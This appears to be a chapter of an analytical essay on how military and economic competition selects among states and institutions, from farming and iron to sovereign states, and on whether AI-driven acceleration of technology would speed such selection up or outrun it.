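States can grow by conquering their rivals, which firms can't do, and the fear of war gives rulers a reason to copy whatever makes a neighbour strong. So if competition reshapes whole societies, rivalry between states is a likely way for it to happen. There is less evidence for selection among states than among firms, because there have never been many states and there are no censuses of their inputs and outputs from periods as early as 1400.

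### Free choices and constrained results

Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society more than people's wishes do. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's claims, but in 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version he called military-economic adaptationism. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises his argument, economic and military competition constrain large-scale outcomes, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices locally and temporarily.

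A king who dislikes cannon can close his foundries, and if his neighbours are busy elsewhere, he may keep his kingdom intact until he dies. But if thirty kingdoms each decide for themselves over three hundred years, those without cannon will tend to lose provinces to those with them, and by the end nearly everyone will live under a ruler who has cannon. A historian of the king's court would find that personality and luck decided the matter, while a historian comparing all thirty kingdoms would find that the technology did. Dafoe thought that both could be right, and that which view fits depends mainly on scale.

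States can resist competitive pressure for a long time. Japan's rulers cut off most foreign trade in the 1630s, and their policy held for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded access to Japanese ports. A new government took power in 1868, and by 1873 it had abolished the feudal domains and introduced conscription. Nobody had conquered Japan, but its leaders had seen what European navies did to China. Japan's eventual opening fits Dafoe's theory, but anyone who used the theory in 1700 to predict that Japan would soon open up would have been about 150 years too early.

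Dafoe treated his theory as a special case of sociotechnical selectionism, the broader theory that societies and their technologies evolve because some arrangements persist and spread while others don't. The broader theory doesn't specify what determines which arrangements survive. If it is military and economic strength, the result looks like determinism, but if it is the approval of priests or the interests of a guild, the result looks more like what critics of determinism describe. Because the broader theory fits both cases, it is hard to refute. It is more useful to ask how strong the military and economic pressure was in a particular place and century.

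### Which societies can survive

*Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), examines how this pressure affects the way people live. ("Anarchy" here means that no authority stands above states.) Its central idea is that states can't freely choose their internal structure, because they need one that lets them compete with other states.

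The essay series The Intelligence Curse adapts two diagrams from the paper. Each plots possible societies by how competitive they are and how well their people live. A hatched area covers every society people could build with their technology. Solid regions within it cover the societies competitive enough to survive war and rivalry. At best, people can choose the most pleasant society in a solid region.

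A new technology makes new societies possible, so the hatched area grows. In the first diagram, some of the new societies are more competitive and better to live in, and welfare goes up. In the second, the technology also makes some better societies possible, but the most competitive new ones are worse to live in. Once somebody builds one of those, a society must be more competitive to survive, and the best one that still can is worse than what people had before.

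Suppose each society has a competitiveness score, and a society survives only if its score is within 10 points of that of the strongest society anyone can build.

| Society | Technology it needs | Competitiveness | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free farmers | None | 50 | 6 |
| Warrior kingdom | None | 55 | 4 |
| Trading republic | A | 70 | 8 |
| Peaceful league | B | 52 | 9 |
| Slave empire | B | 80 | 2 |

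At first the strongest possible society scores 55, so any society above 45 survives, and people can live as free farmers with a welfare of 6. If someone invents technology A, the survival threshold rises to 60. Only the trading republic survives, and welfare rises to 8. If someone invents technology B instead, people could in principle live in the peaceful league with a welfare of 9, but the slave empire raises the threshold to 70 and is the only society that survives. Welfare falls to 2, although B looked useful and hardly anyone wanted the empire. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes *Anarchy as Architect* on the general point that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

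The result depends on how strict the competition is. If societies could survive within 30 points of the strongest instead of 10, the bar after technology B would be 50. The peaceful league would survive, and the same invention would raise welfare from 6 to 9. A sea, a mountain range or a reliable ally might provide that margin. The diagrams don't show how long a society below the bar lasts or whether it ends through invasion or reform, and the argument about speed depends on both.

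MacInnes and colleagues use bronze and iron as one example. According to The Intelligence Curse, bronze weapons were highly effective, but bronze was so scarce that a state could equip only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors. That elite dominated the battlefield and held power. When smiths learned to work iron, states could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power became less centralised, and economic inequality fell.

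The number of states also grew. According to Broadstreet's *Blood and Iron*, hundreds of city-states replaced a few Mycenaean kingdoms in Greece, about a fifty-fold increase by conservative estimates. Small states also replaced the Hittite Empire in the northern Levant. The proposed explanation is that iron let small states field armies that could compete with those of larger ones.

Iron weapons may not be the only reason many small states appeared. The Hittite Empire collapsed and Egypt withdrew from the southern Levant, leaving a power vacuum in which small states might have formed even without iron. Assyria, Persia and Rome later used iron weapons to build enormous and very unequal empires. Iron probably ended the advantage of a small bronze-armed elite, but it didn't guarantee that equal societies would win. A better test of iron's effect would be whether large states broke up first where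 iron arrived first.

A review in La Vie des idées describes a related theory by the political scientist Carles Boix, in which producers and looters fight to control violence after a stateless society breaks down. The state becomes a monarchy, a republic or a mixture depending on which side has the advantage in fighting technology, and each form has its own level of inequality. Boix's theory also predicts that all three forms stifle innovation and growth. If so, a society can win a military contest without being one that economic incentives would favour, which is a problem for premise 2.

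### The spread of farming

Farming is the oldest case people cite, and probably the largest. Assadi explains that it produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations led farmers and foragers to fight over land, the farmers tended to win. If a valley could feed either 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the farmers would have a ten-to-one advantage in numbers, even if they were shorter and sicker than the foragers, as early farmers often were.

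Assadi argues that the change to farming, which Jared Diamond called the worst mistake in human history, wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it. A family might well choose to plant a field to get through a bad winter, but Stone Age people had no means of coordinating across continents, so no one could have chosen between a world of farmers and a world of foragers.

Conquest and imitation both seem to have helped farming spread. Foragers gradually migrated, died or took up farming. Selection acted on communities where farmers' descendants replaced foragers, but the practice also spread without a community ending when foragers learned to farm because their neighbours were crowding them out. Assadi offers territorial competition as a plausible reading of the evidence and doesn't claim to settle how much each route contributed.

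If farmers went from 1% to 99% of humanity in ten thousand years, their growth advantage, s, averaged only about 0.09% a year. Selection within each valley was probably much stronger, but farming also took time to spread from one valley to the next, which lowers the average. The takeover formula assumes that every unit competes with every other, whereas a farming village competes only with its neighbours. If the frontier of farming advances by a kilometre a year, it needs 3,000 years to cross 3,000 kilometres, even if farmers take over each valley within a generation.

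In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, the historian Ian Morris links a society's values to the way it captures energy. Foragers live on wild plants and animals, farmers on domesticated ones, and industrial societies on coal, oil and gas as well. The Intelligence Curse draws on Morris for the claim that almost all farming societies, unlike the foragers before them, became hierarchical and patriarchal.

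That pattern might come from selection, if hierarchical farmers conquered egalitarian ones, or from similar causes within each society. The exceptions suggest that causes within societies mattered. The Intelligence Curse cites an argument that the less patriarchal farming societies mostly used hoes rather than ploughs, which give more of an advantage to people with strong upper bodies, usually men. Each household could respond to that incentive separately, without one society replacing another.

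The timing is also hard to explain if farming alone produced hierarchy. Large differences in wealth that lasted for generations appeared only at the end of the Neolithic, at least four thousand years after farming began. One explanation is that early farmers actively suppressed anyone who tried to get far ahead, until new farming methods made property more valuable relative to labour and early states gave a few people the power to protect their property. On this account, hierarchy gained little advantage from farming itself and more from later inventions, and a culture of equality may have lasted for some time even after them.

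### The sovereign state

The European case is more recent and better dated. By the early fourteenth century, three kinds of government were competing for the wealth from long-distance trade. Kings ruled territorial states such as France. City-states such as Venice governed themselves and some land nearby. City-leagues, the best known being the Hanseatic League, joined trading towns scattered over a wide area. The cities did very well at first, but by about 1650 territorial states had displaced both city-states and city-leagues.

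Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, attributes the success of sovereign states over city-states and city-leagues to sovereignty, meaning a single final authority within fixed borders. City-states accepted borders but often had no clear hierarchy inside them, and city-leagues had neither borders nor hierarchy. Suppose twenty towns agree to share the cost of ships to fight pirates. Each town gains if the others pay and it doesn't. A king can tax a town that refuses, but a league of equals has much less power to make it pay.

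Kings could also standardise coins, weights and measures, though they did it gradually. A merchant who adopted better weights on his own confused his customers, but a king could make the whole town change together. Common standards made trade cheaper, which went along with a greater capacity for war. A king could also make believable promises, because a foreign ruler who signed a treaty with him knew who had to keep it and where his authority ended, whereas a league's negotiator might not speak for all its towns.

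This account includes all three routes from incentive to outcome: sovereign states were better at war, rulers elsewhere copied them, and people and towns switched sides, or, in Spruyt's phrase, "voted with their feet". Sovereign rulers also preferred to deal with other sovereign rulers, so the growth advantage of sovereign states, s, would have risen with their share. If sovereign states governed a tenth of the people involved in 1300 and nine-tenths in 1650, s averaged about 1.3% a year, but it may have been much lower at the beginning.

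Charles Tilly argued that war was the main force selecting among European states. Rulers built tax offices and bureaucracies to get the money and soldiers they needed to fight, and those who failed lost their land to those who succeeded. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, an average fall of 0.75% a year. Marriages, inheritances and voluntary unions account for some of the fall, so this rate overstates how often conquest ended a state.

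Spruyt warns against looking at the institution that won, finding something it does well, and concluding that it won for that reason. He recommends studying the choices people had at the time. This is harder for states than for firms, because politics has no equivalent of profit to measure how well an arrangement is doing. He claims only that the sovereign state beat the available alternatives, which is Alchian's version of selection, not Friedman's. One exception was the Dutch Republic, a loose union of seven provinces that was among the richest countries in Europe in 1650.

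The sovereign state spread faster outside Europe, and for different reasons. Spruyt says in *War, Trade, and State Formation* that the European form displaced its rivals at home and was then transplanted to the rest of the world, where state formation happened on a highly compressed timetable under outside pressure. When a colony inherits its borders and ministries from an empire, they haven't been shaped by several centuries of competition with its neighbours. They may suit local conditions badly, and their presence is poor evidence that they would have beaten local alternatives.

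War may also be necessary to keep large states together once they exist. *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019) describes a 2013 theory by Peter Turchin and colleagues that intense warfare produced the institutions that support large, complex societies, and that local institutions tend to replace them when there is no outside competition. An official who gives every job to his cousins does well inside the state but weakens it against its enemies. If the enemies go away, only the first effect is left. Selection therefore acts both within states and between them, and peace can change institutions as well as war can.

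### Industry and freer citizens

The Intelligence Curse applies the same reasoning to the past two centuries. Industrial states needed efficient markets, educated workers, consumers with money, and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs to work. Rulers therefore had a reason to treat productive citizens well, and citizens had some bargaining power because the economy and the army needed them. The essays also credit the Enlightenment, but argue that material incentives greatly strengthened its effect. Advanced AI raises the question of whether this arrangement would last if states no longer needed workers.

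In the RAND study *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*, Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent (2024) use a series of historical cases to argue that countries gain an advantage by meeting the particular economic, social and military demands of their era. So if those demands change and a country's institutions don't adapt, the country can fall behind without getting any worse at what it does.

Education fits this account better than freedom does. *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) quotes Joseph Stalin as saying in 1931 that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or go under. His government built factories and schools very quickly, killed millions of its own people, and was on the winning side in 1945. The Soviet Union's breakup in 1991 could count as selection against unfree states, but by then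 it had lasted about seventy years, and China has grown very fast since 1978 without becoming a liberal democracy.

It is also unclear how much selection contributed to the spread of democracy. Conquest helped in West Germany and Japan, where the Allies oversaw new constitutions after 1945. Elsewhere people campaigned for the vote because they wanted it. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when no rival was threatening to overtake it by doing so first. Countries also copied prosperous democracies, perhaps without knowing whether democracy had caused the prosperity. The incentives may have made freedom practical for states that wanted it, which is a weaker claim than that rivalry forced it on them.

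If the weaker claim is right, people had more choice, but their choice still depended on the incentives. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse institutions, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. A government that can live on oil revenue has less need of its citizens' work and taxes. The pattern is some evidence for a link between a state's needs and its treatment of people, since it appears among countries that exist at the same time and have access to the same ideas about liberty.

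### How often groups and states disappear

A group-level trait can spread only as fast as groups replace or copy one another. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) inferred from the extinction of groups in New Guinea that a single trait that benefits groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread by replacement. If spreading means going from 1% to 50% of groups, s is about 0.5% to 0.9% a year.

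Tilly's count implies a similar limit for European states. Even if only states without some favoured trait disappeared, and the total number of states kept falling by 0.75% a year, the trait would take about 520 years to go from 1% of states to half. In practice, some states with the trait would disappear too, so it would take longer.

The change can happen faster than these figures suggest, for two reasons. A victorious group spreads all of its traits together, so ten useful customs don't take ten times as long to spread as one. Conquest also adds people to one state while removing them from the other. Suppose two states have a million people each, and the one with conscription takes a province of 200,000 from the one without. The ratio of people living under conscription to people living without it rises from 1 to 1.5 in a single war. If the state with conscription instead grew peacefully,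 2% a year faster than the other, the same change would take about twenty years.

Conquest has also become much rarer. Tanisha Fazal's research on what she calls state death found that war and annexation regularly eliminated states before 1945 and have almost never done so since. The number of states has grown instead, with United Nations membership rising from 51 in 1945 to 193 now. Selection through the death of states has therefore nearly stopped, and an estimate of its speed based on the years 1500 to 1900 would be far too high for the period since 1945.

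States can still change because they fear one another, and there are better measurements of this. Milner and Solstad studied the use of twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over almost two hundred years. They wanted to explain why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

Milner and Solstad start from the resistance to new technology that Mokyr described. In most countries, foreign sources of technology account for around 90% or more of technology-based productivity growth. But governments often side with the old industries' lobbies by restricting imports or granting monopolies. According to an earlier estimate that Milner and Solstad cite, such lobbies account for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. A government will usually oppose these lobbies only if it has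 a strong reason.

A threat from abroad can be that reason. If one country holds 70% of the world's military and industrial strength, the others have little to gain by racing each other, but if five countries hold 20% each, any of them could be in danger within a few years of falling behind. Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated, and that changes in concentration came before changes in adoption. They also found that governments' policies to promote technology were related to worries about rising competition.

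The study has more than 90,000 observations, but they contain much less information about rivalry than that many independent observations would, because every country faces the same world distribution of power in any one year. That leaves fewer than two hundred years to compare, and the distribution changes slowly. Something else that affected the whole world, such as a fall in shipping costs, could produce part of the pattern. The link to government policy makes rivalry a more believable explanation than the timing alone would.

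Milner and Solstad mostly measured foresight. A minister sees a stronger neighbour and builds a railway, so railways can spread without any state being eliminated. This makes premise 3 less secure for states than for firms. Replacing states took centuries, but threatened governments have changed course within years, as Japan's did after 1868. The same seems to be happening with AI. Wang's *Generative AI-Making and State-Making* (2025) describes how competition over national control of AI is changing what states do, and their leaders' perception of rivalry is enough to drive this change.

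### Why weak and inefficient countries survive

San Marino, Monaco and Liechtenstein have little more than 100,000 people between them, and none could defend itself against a determined neighbour. Their survival is hard to explain if rivalry removes uncompetitive states.

The survival of three tiny states does little to undermine the theory, because selection concerns the share of people who live under a given arrangement, and these states barely affect that share. They aren't obviously uncompetitive either, since all three are rich and two have done well from banking and low taxes. But their survival does show that a weak state can last if it has friendly neighbours or isn't worth the trouble of conquering. The solid regions in the diagrams of MacInnes and colleagues would have to include societies like that.

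Large countries also keep practices that seem to hold them back. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. He thinks they could become more competitive by relaxing the rules. If cheaper and cleaner energy added 0.1 percentage points to a country's annual growth, selection would take about 4,600 years to raise the share of the world economy under relaxed rules from 1% to half. So we would expect strict rules to survive if selection were slow, but also if there were no selection on energy policy at all.

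A reader of a post by Wei Dai raised a more basic objection. Dai had argued that AI would greatly increase economies of scale and so push countries towards central control of their economies. The reader agreed that direct military competition would create such a pressure, but without it he didn't see what would make a less efficient country disappear. Voters in a badly run country might replace the government, but then governments would be competing to please voters rather than to be efficient.

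Dai replied that inefficient countries would survive but control a shrinking share of the world's resources and have less say in its future. The reader answered that this would matter only if governments thought that far ahead and acted on it, because a country's share of resources doesn't itself affect how it is run. Dai thought other pressures would push governments toward efficiency in the meantime, including domestic politics, military conflict, and the desire of leaders and voters for power and prestige.

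Each seems right about a different result. Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 1%. After a century, the first has about 88% of their combined output. This can happen without any government noticing, so Dai is right that competition can shift the balance of the world without killing anyone. But the people in the second country are about 2.7 times as rich as their great-grandparents, and they still live under their own laws. If the first country doesn't want to invade or bully them, and they don't envy it enough to copy it, they can live this way for another century.

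## Whether faster technological progress speeds selection up or outruns it

Premise 4 of the argument about speed is that faster technological progress shortens the time selection needs. The takeover time is inversely proportional to the growth advantage, s, so the premise holds only if faster progress increases s. It may, but an economy can also grow ten times as fast while s stays the same.

### Counting in doublings

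Suppose a type's growth advantage is always a tenth of the economy's growth rate, g. To rise from 1% of a population to 50%, its odds must increase 99-fold, so the takeover time is

T = ln 99 / (0.1 g) ≈ 46 / g

A takeover of this kind takes about 1,530 years at 3% annual growth and 153 years at 30%. The economy doubles about 66 times in either case, because the takeover time and the doubling time, (ln 2)/g, are both inversely proportional to the growth rate g. Faster growth therefore shortens the takeover but doesn't change how many doublings it requires.

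This calculation and the others below with invented numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Sixty-six doublings would make the economy more than 70 billion billion times larger, which is hard to imagine at any speed. If only ten more doublings are possible, the same takeover finishes only if s is at least about two-thirds of the growth rate. A change in institutions that takes only three doublings, like the one in the first section, needs an even larger advantage. Even a favoured type that began with 10% of the population would reach half within three doublings only if s were slightly larger than the economy's growth rate. Faster growth therefore matters most for types that already have large advantages.

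Faster economic growth does not speed up the takeover by a type whose advantage is a fixed number of percentage points. If that advantage, s, is 0.3 percentage points a year, the takeover lasts 1,530 years whether the economy grows at 3% or 30% a year.

The investors discussed earlier show how both cases can arise. At a return of 5%, the one who saved four-fifths of her return needed about a hundred years to own 95% of the pair's wealth. At a return of 50%, she would need about twelve, because each of them saves a fixed share of the return, so a higher return widens the gap between their growth rates. Ben, by contrast, gained on Ada by keeping a larger fraction of his wealth each year. A higher return multiplies both fortunes by the same factor, so he still gains only about 3% a year on her.

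Ben also loses about 2% a year because he bets on rain once a year and misjudges how likely it is. If he and Ada bet twice a year, his errors would lose him about 4% a year, more than his patience gains him, and in the long run Ada would own almost everything. So acceleration can change which type wins as well as how long it takes.

Faster technological progress probably speeds up selection among firms that reinvest a share of their profits, if better technology raises the profits of all of them. But if a religious group grows 1% a year faster than its neighbours because its members have more children, it would take as long as before to become dominant, since new machines don't make children grow up sooner.

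Fast growth doesn't guarantee strong selection among firms either. China's economy grew much faster than the American one in the years that Hsieh and Klenow studied, yet labour and capital were less evenly allocated among its factories. This is a reason not to assume that s rises with g, though it isn't a clean test of what new technology would do, because China was partly catching up with techniques that already existed elsewhere.

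### Earlier accelerations

Growth has sped up enormously before. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled human history as a few periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes. He used 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce. For most of history, these came from population estimates, on the assumption that people lived close to subsistence. His preferred version of the model has three modes.

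| Mode | Time for world product to double | When it became dominant | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

In Hanson's interpretation, a new mode begins as a small sector inside the old economy. It grows at its own rate from the start but has little noticeable effect on total growth until it is large. This makes it an extreme case of a favoured type, since the old economy hardly grows by comparison. It has to double only about 6.6 times to go from 1% of the economy to half. With Hanson's doubling times, that takes about 6,000 years for farming and about 40 years for industry. The figure for industry rises to a century if world product doubles every fifteen years, as in another version of his model.

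This is the best historical support for premise 4. People, firms and states that grow in the new way can displace the rest at roughly the new rate of growth. If advanced AI started a growth mode that doubled the economy every two years, those growing this way could rise from 1% to half of the economy in about thirteen years. But this applies only to traits that the new growth depends on. For example, if the new mode works equally well under two kinds of constitution, its speed doesn't favor either one.

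Hanson also asked how fast another growth mode might be. His preferred model, extrapolated from the earlier transitions, gave a doubling time of about two weeks. A version with four modes gave doubling times from 0.05 to four years. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes his paper as the main attempt to explore whether such a transition could happen again.

These numbers are weak evidence about the future. They rest on two transitions between human economies, plus an earlier period of growth in animal brains that isn't directly comparable. The preferred model would have dated the next mode to 1976 or 1996, both already past when Hanson wrote. It also implied that industry's six-year doubling time would dominate by around 2020, but the world economy still grows at only about 3% a year. Much of the early data is guesswork, and a commenter on *Does economic history point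 toward a singularity?* who had built a statistical model of long-run growth thought the data was so bad that fancy mathematics might add little to a verbal debate.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a reason to expect another acceleration without extending Hanson's curve. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

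Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. On trends up to early 2025, the amount of computing hardware available to run AI systems was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a system of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends let the number of systems of a given ability grow about 25-fold a year. If AI does 1% as much research as people do and both trends continue, it would do roughly a quarter as much as people after one year, about six times as much after two, and well over a hundred times as much after three. Almost all the growth in research would then come from AI.

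Much depends on whether those trends last until AI can do a researcher's whole job, and for a few years afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits, such as the supply of electric power, but think training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching them. Some discoveries also need slow experiments, so a hundred times as much research would make progress less than a hundred times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields like mathematics and computer science, and less in drug development or particle physics.

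If technological progress and every step of selection both ran ten times as fast, changes that used to take decades to centuries would take years to decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the speedup would be less uniform. To show why, they imagine the past century with the same inventions but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Technology that advances ten times as fast has the same effect, because people have a tenth as much time to think and deliberate per invention. They also compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

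MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly worry about bad decisions, but their thought experiment also implies that foresight would shape less of the outcome. A government with a tenth of the usual time per invention has less chance to see a danger coming and change course. Selection can happen without deliberation, but it requires firms to grow, buildings to go up and workers to move, and some of those steps are slow too.

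### Why adoption may still take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put most weight on these slow steps. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes four stages that people often conflate. Invention is developing new AI methods, and innovation is developing products that use them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which its use spreads, which may require new laws, new habits and reorganised firms. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives an example of each stage: a large language model, a code editor built on it, a person who uses the editor to make a simple app, and perhaps eventually a world in which software is extremely personalised.

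Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades. The assumptions that Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies behind this view do not include the idea that AI will stop improving. A guide to the thesis, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology after the release of GPT-5, explains that better capabilities can't remove obstacles outside the AI system. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the consequences of failing to modernise it are now obvious. The guide also points out that earlier technologies have already sped up much of what is easy to speed up, so the tasks AI does well are often not the ones holding an organisation back.

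Other evidence suggests faster adoption. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people have taken up AI faster than most technologies in history, and that adoption has sped up from one technology to the next. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, 62% of Americans reported using generative AI for work or personal use by May 2026.

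Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people in a day, but this doesn't show how many use it, for how long or for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day, but use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That change removed one obstacle to use almost at once, but it's harder to see how a change in a product could reform air traffic control.

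Selection depends on which of these measures changes a firm's growth. Suppose every potter in town gets an AI assistant in the same month. If it saves each of them the same amount, no workshop gains an advantage, however fast the assistant spread. A gap in growth appears if only one workshop can reorganise itself around the assistant, and only after it has done so. The 62% figure gives little indication of how often that happens.

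Kapoor and Narayanan, in a May 2026 issue of *AI as Normal Technology*, repeated their view that many speed limits delay the economic effect of a new capability. They also accepted that AI agents can now work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. With three colleagues, they examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for not releasing the code or logs, which would have let others check the claim, but thought the experiment added to the mounting evidence that agents can work this way.

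In the guide, they concede that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps to build a better one. In another May 2026 post, about misuse, they also concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisational adoption. The point also applies more widely. If a state or a criminal gang can damage a slow rival with a new weapon, the rival loses resources before it finishes reorganising, and the obstacles to adoption that slowed its growth do nothing to protect it.

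### Steps that do not speed up

Suppose one kind of organisation takes twenty years to replace another. Fifteen of those years are spent on tasks that AI could speed up, like designing products, writing software and finding out which methods work. The other five are spent on building permits, construction and a court case. If AI makes the first group of tasks ten times as fast, the cycle falls to 1.5 + 5 = 6.5 years, so replacement is only about three times as fast. If AI makes them a thousand times as fast, the cycle still takes slightly more than five years. No improvement in these tasks alone can make replacement more than four times as fast.

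The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) applies similar arithmetic to a whole economy. In its example, one industry writes opinion pieces and the other constructs buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times as fast but doesn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size, because people still want buildings and more opinion pieces are a poor substitute for them. Some of the essay's doubts about what AI can do are now dated, but this point doesn't depend on them.

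Elections are the clearest example of a step that technology does not speed up, because a constitution fixes their dates. Courts could use AI to read documents faster, but the parties still need time to respond, and judges may refuse to delegate the decision. Builders still have to wait for concrete to set, and human careers still last about forty years.

Some delays that seem fixed would shorten if the new method's advantage were large enough. In the earlier example, potters kept using their old kilns for up to forty years because the price of a pot stayed above the running cost of £6 per pot. If a new method cut the price to £5, they would close their kilns that week, even if the kilns were new. The delay lasted forty years partly because the improvement was small. A career can end early for a similar reason.

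Competition can also speed up the slow steps themselves. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an analysis in which Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argues that even when technology can improve itself, its adoption doesn't accelerate in the same way. The title's reference to Schumpeterian displacement suggests that new firms can displace established firms that adopt slowly. A company founded last year has no old procedures to disrupt, unlike the older American factories that lost the most when they adopted AI.

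The shortest possible cycle depends on the steps that even newcomers can't avoid, so a firm that needs five years to reorganise doesn't set a five-year minimum for its industry. In the twenty-year example, if renting an existing building and settling disputes privately cut a new firm's unavoidable steps from five years to one, the cycle would fall to 2.5 years. But newcomers would still need customers, staff and permission to operate, and incumbents may help to write the rules about permission.

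Where newcomers can't enter, slow steps can last for a very long time. According to The Gradient's essay, London Underground drivers earned close to twice the national median wage in 2023, although the technology to replace them wholly or partly had existed for decades. The Underground is a public service, and nobody can dig a rival network beneath the same streets. A cheaper way to run trains therefore can't spread through a competitor's growth and has to wait until the people in charge decide to adopt it.

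### How rapid change can outrun selection

The objections so far imply that selection will speed up less than technology does. Assadi goes further and argues, citing Allan Dafoe's 2015 paper on technological determinism, that rapid technological change can prevent selection from finishing at all.

An institution may be advantageous at one level of technology and useless or harmful at the next. Suppose that with wood-fired kilns, large workshops grow 2% a year faster than small ones. At that rate, they would need 230 years to go from 1% of the trade to half. After fifty years, when they have about 2.7%, someone invents a cheap gas kiln that works best in small workshops, and the large ones begin to lose share. A historian who found mostly small workshops both before and after the invention might wrongly conclude that competition had no influence on size, when in fact it had favored large workshops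 for too short a time to make them common.

Assadi argues that fast changes between levels of technology prevent selective sweeps by institutions that suit only one level. In biology, a selective sweep is the spread of a favoured type through nearly the whole population. He illustrates this with the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a sensible criticism only if the next war will be very different. For example, an army can't evolve towards the best way of using cavalry if tanks arrive first.

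Assadi uses this to explain why choice and imitation seem to shape modern life more than selection does. Countries can keep strict rules on nuclear power, and constitutions can outlive the reasons for them, because the pressure on any particular practice rarely lasts long enough to remove it. He thinks it would be a mistake to conclude from the past two centuries alone that competition doesn't matter much in the long run.

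The main reason is that technological change may eventually slow down or stop. Selection would then have enough time to take full effect at a single level of technology. An advantage of 0.1% a year, like the one imagined earlier for relaxed nuclear rules, is far too small to matter now but would matter if technology stayed the same for ten thousand years. The practices that won could remain dominant indefinitely, since no new technology would change which practices were advantageous. Farming societies dominated the world for thousands of years, until industry changed what gave a society an advantage.

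Assadi's second reason concerns slack. Income per person can't grow forever if there is a limit to how much wealth people can extract from fixed resources. If population kept growing once that limit was reached, incomes would fall back towards subsistence, and people would have less to spare for practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage. Both reasons imply that selection would be strongest after the period of rapid progress.

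This seems to contradict premise 4 directly, but rapid progress may weaken selection only temporarily. If the stock of useful discoveries is limited, faster research uses it up sooner. For example, if three hundred years of progress remain at the old rate, they would take thirty years at ten times that rate, and the long period of stable technology would begin within the lifetime of people alive at the start. Rapid progress would then have weakened selection for a generation and brought forward the conditions in which it is strongest. Nobody knows how large the stock is, so this is only a possibility.

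### Regime life and takeover time

The case for acceleration and Assadi's case against it can both be put in terms of one ratio. Call a period in which the same technology determines which traits are advantageous a technological regime. If L is how long the regime lasts and T is the takeover time from 1% to half, the ratio is

R = L / T

If R is 1, a type that starts the regime at 1% reaches 50% just as the regime ends. The type has time to take over almost completely if R is much larger, but gains little if R is much smaller.

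Suppose a regime used to last 50 years and the favoured type had an advantage of 5% a year. The table shows what happens if technology then changes ten times as fast, depending on how much selection accelerates.

| Technology | Selection | Regime life (L) | Takeover time (T) | Ratio (R) | Share at end of regime, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | Original speed | 50 years | 92 years | 0.54 | 11% |
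| 10 times as fast | Original speed | 5 years | 92 years | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| 10 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 5 years | 18 years | 0.27 | 3.4% |
| 10 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 5 years | 9 years | 0.54 | 11% |
| 10 times as fast | 20 times as fast | 5 years | 4.6 years | 1.09 | 60% |

The ratio rises only if selection accelerates more than technology does. Premise 4 is weaker and requires only that the takeover time falls. In the third row, selection is five times as fast as before, so premise 4 is true, but the favoured type spreads less before the technology changes. In the fourth row, the same events happen within each regime, but in a tenth of the time.

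The twenty-year replacement cycle gives a result close to the third row. Technology became ten times as fast and replacement only about three times as fast, so the ratio would fall to less than a third of its old value. But this assumes that the regime becomes ten times shorter, which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives a reason to doubt. A new method changes what is advantageous only once somebody uses it. If inventors produce a better kiln every year but potters rebuild only every ten years, competition between workshops depends on the kilns they have, and the regime lasts about ten years. Slow adoption therefore lengthens L as well as T, so it delays change without necessarily letting technology outrun selection.

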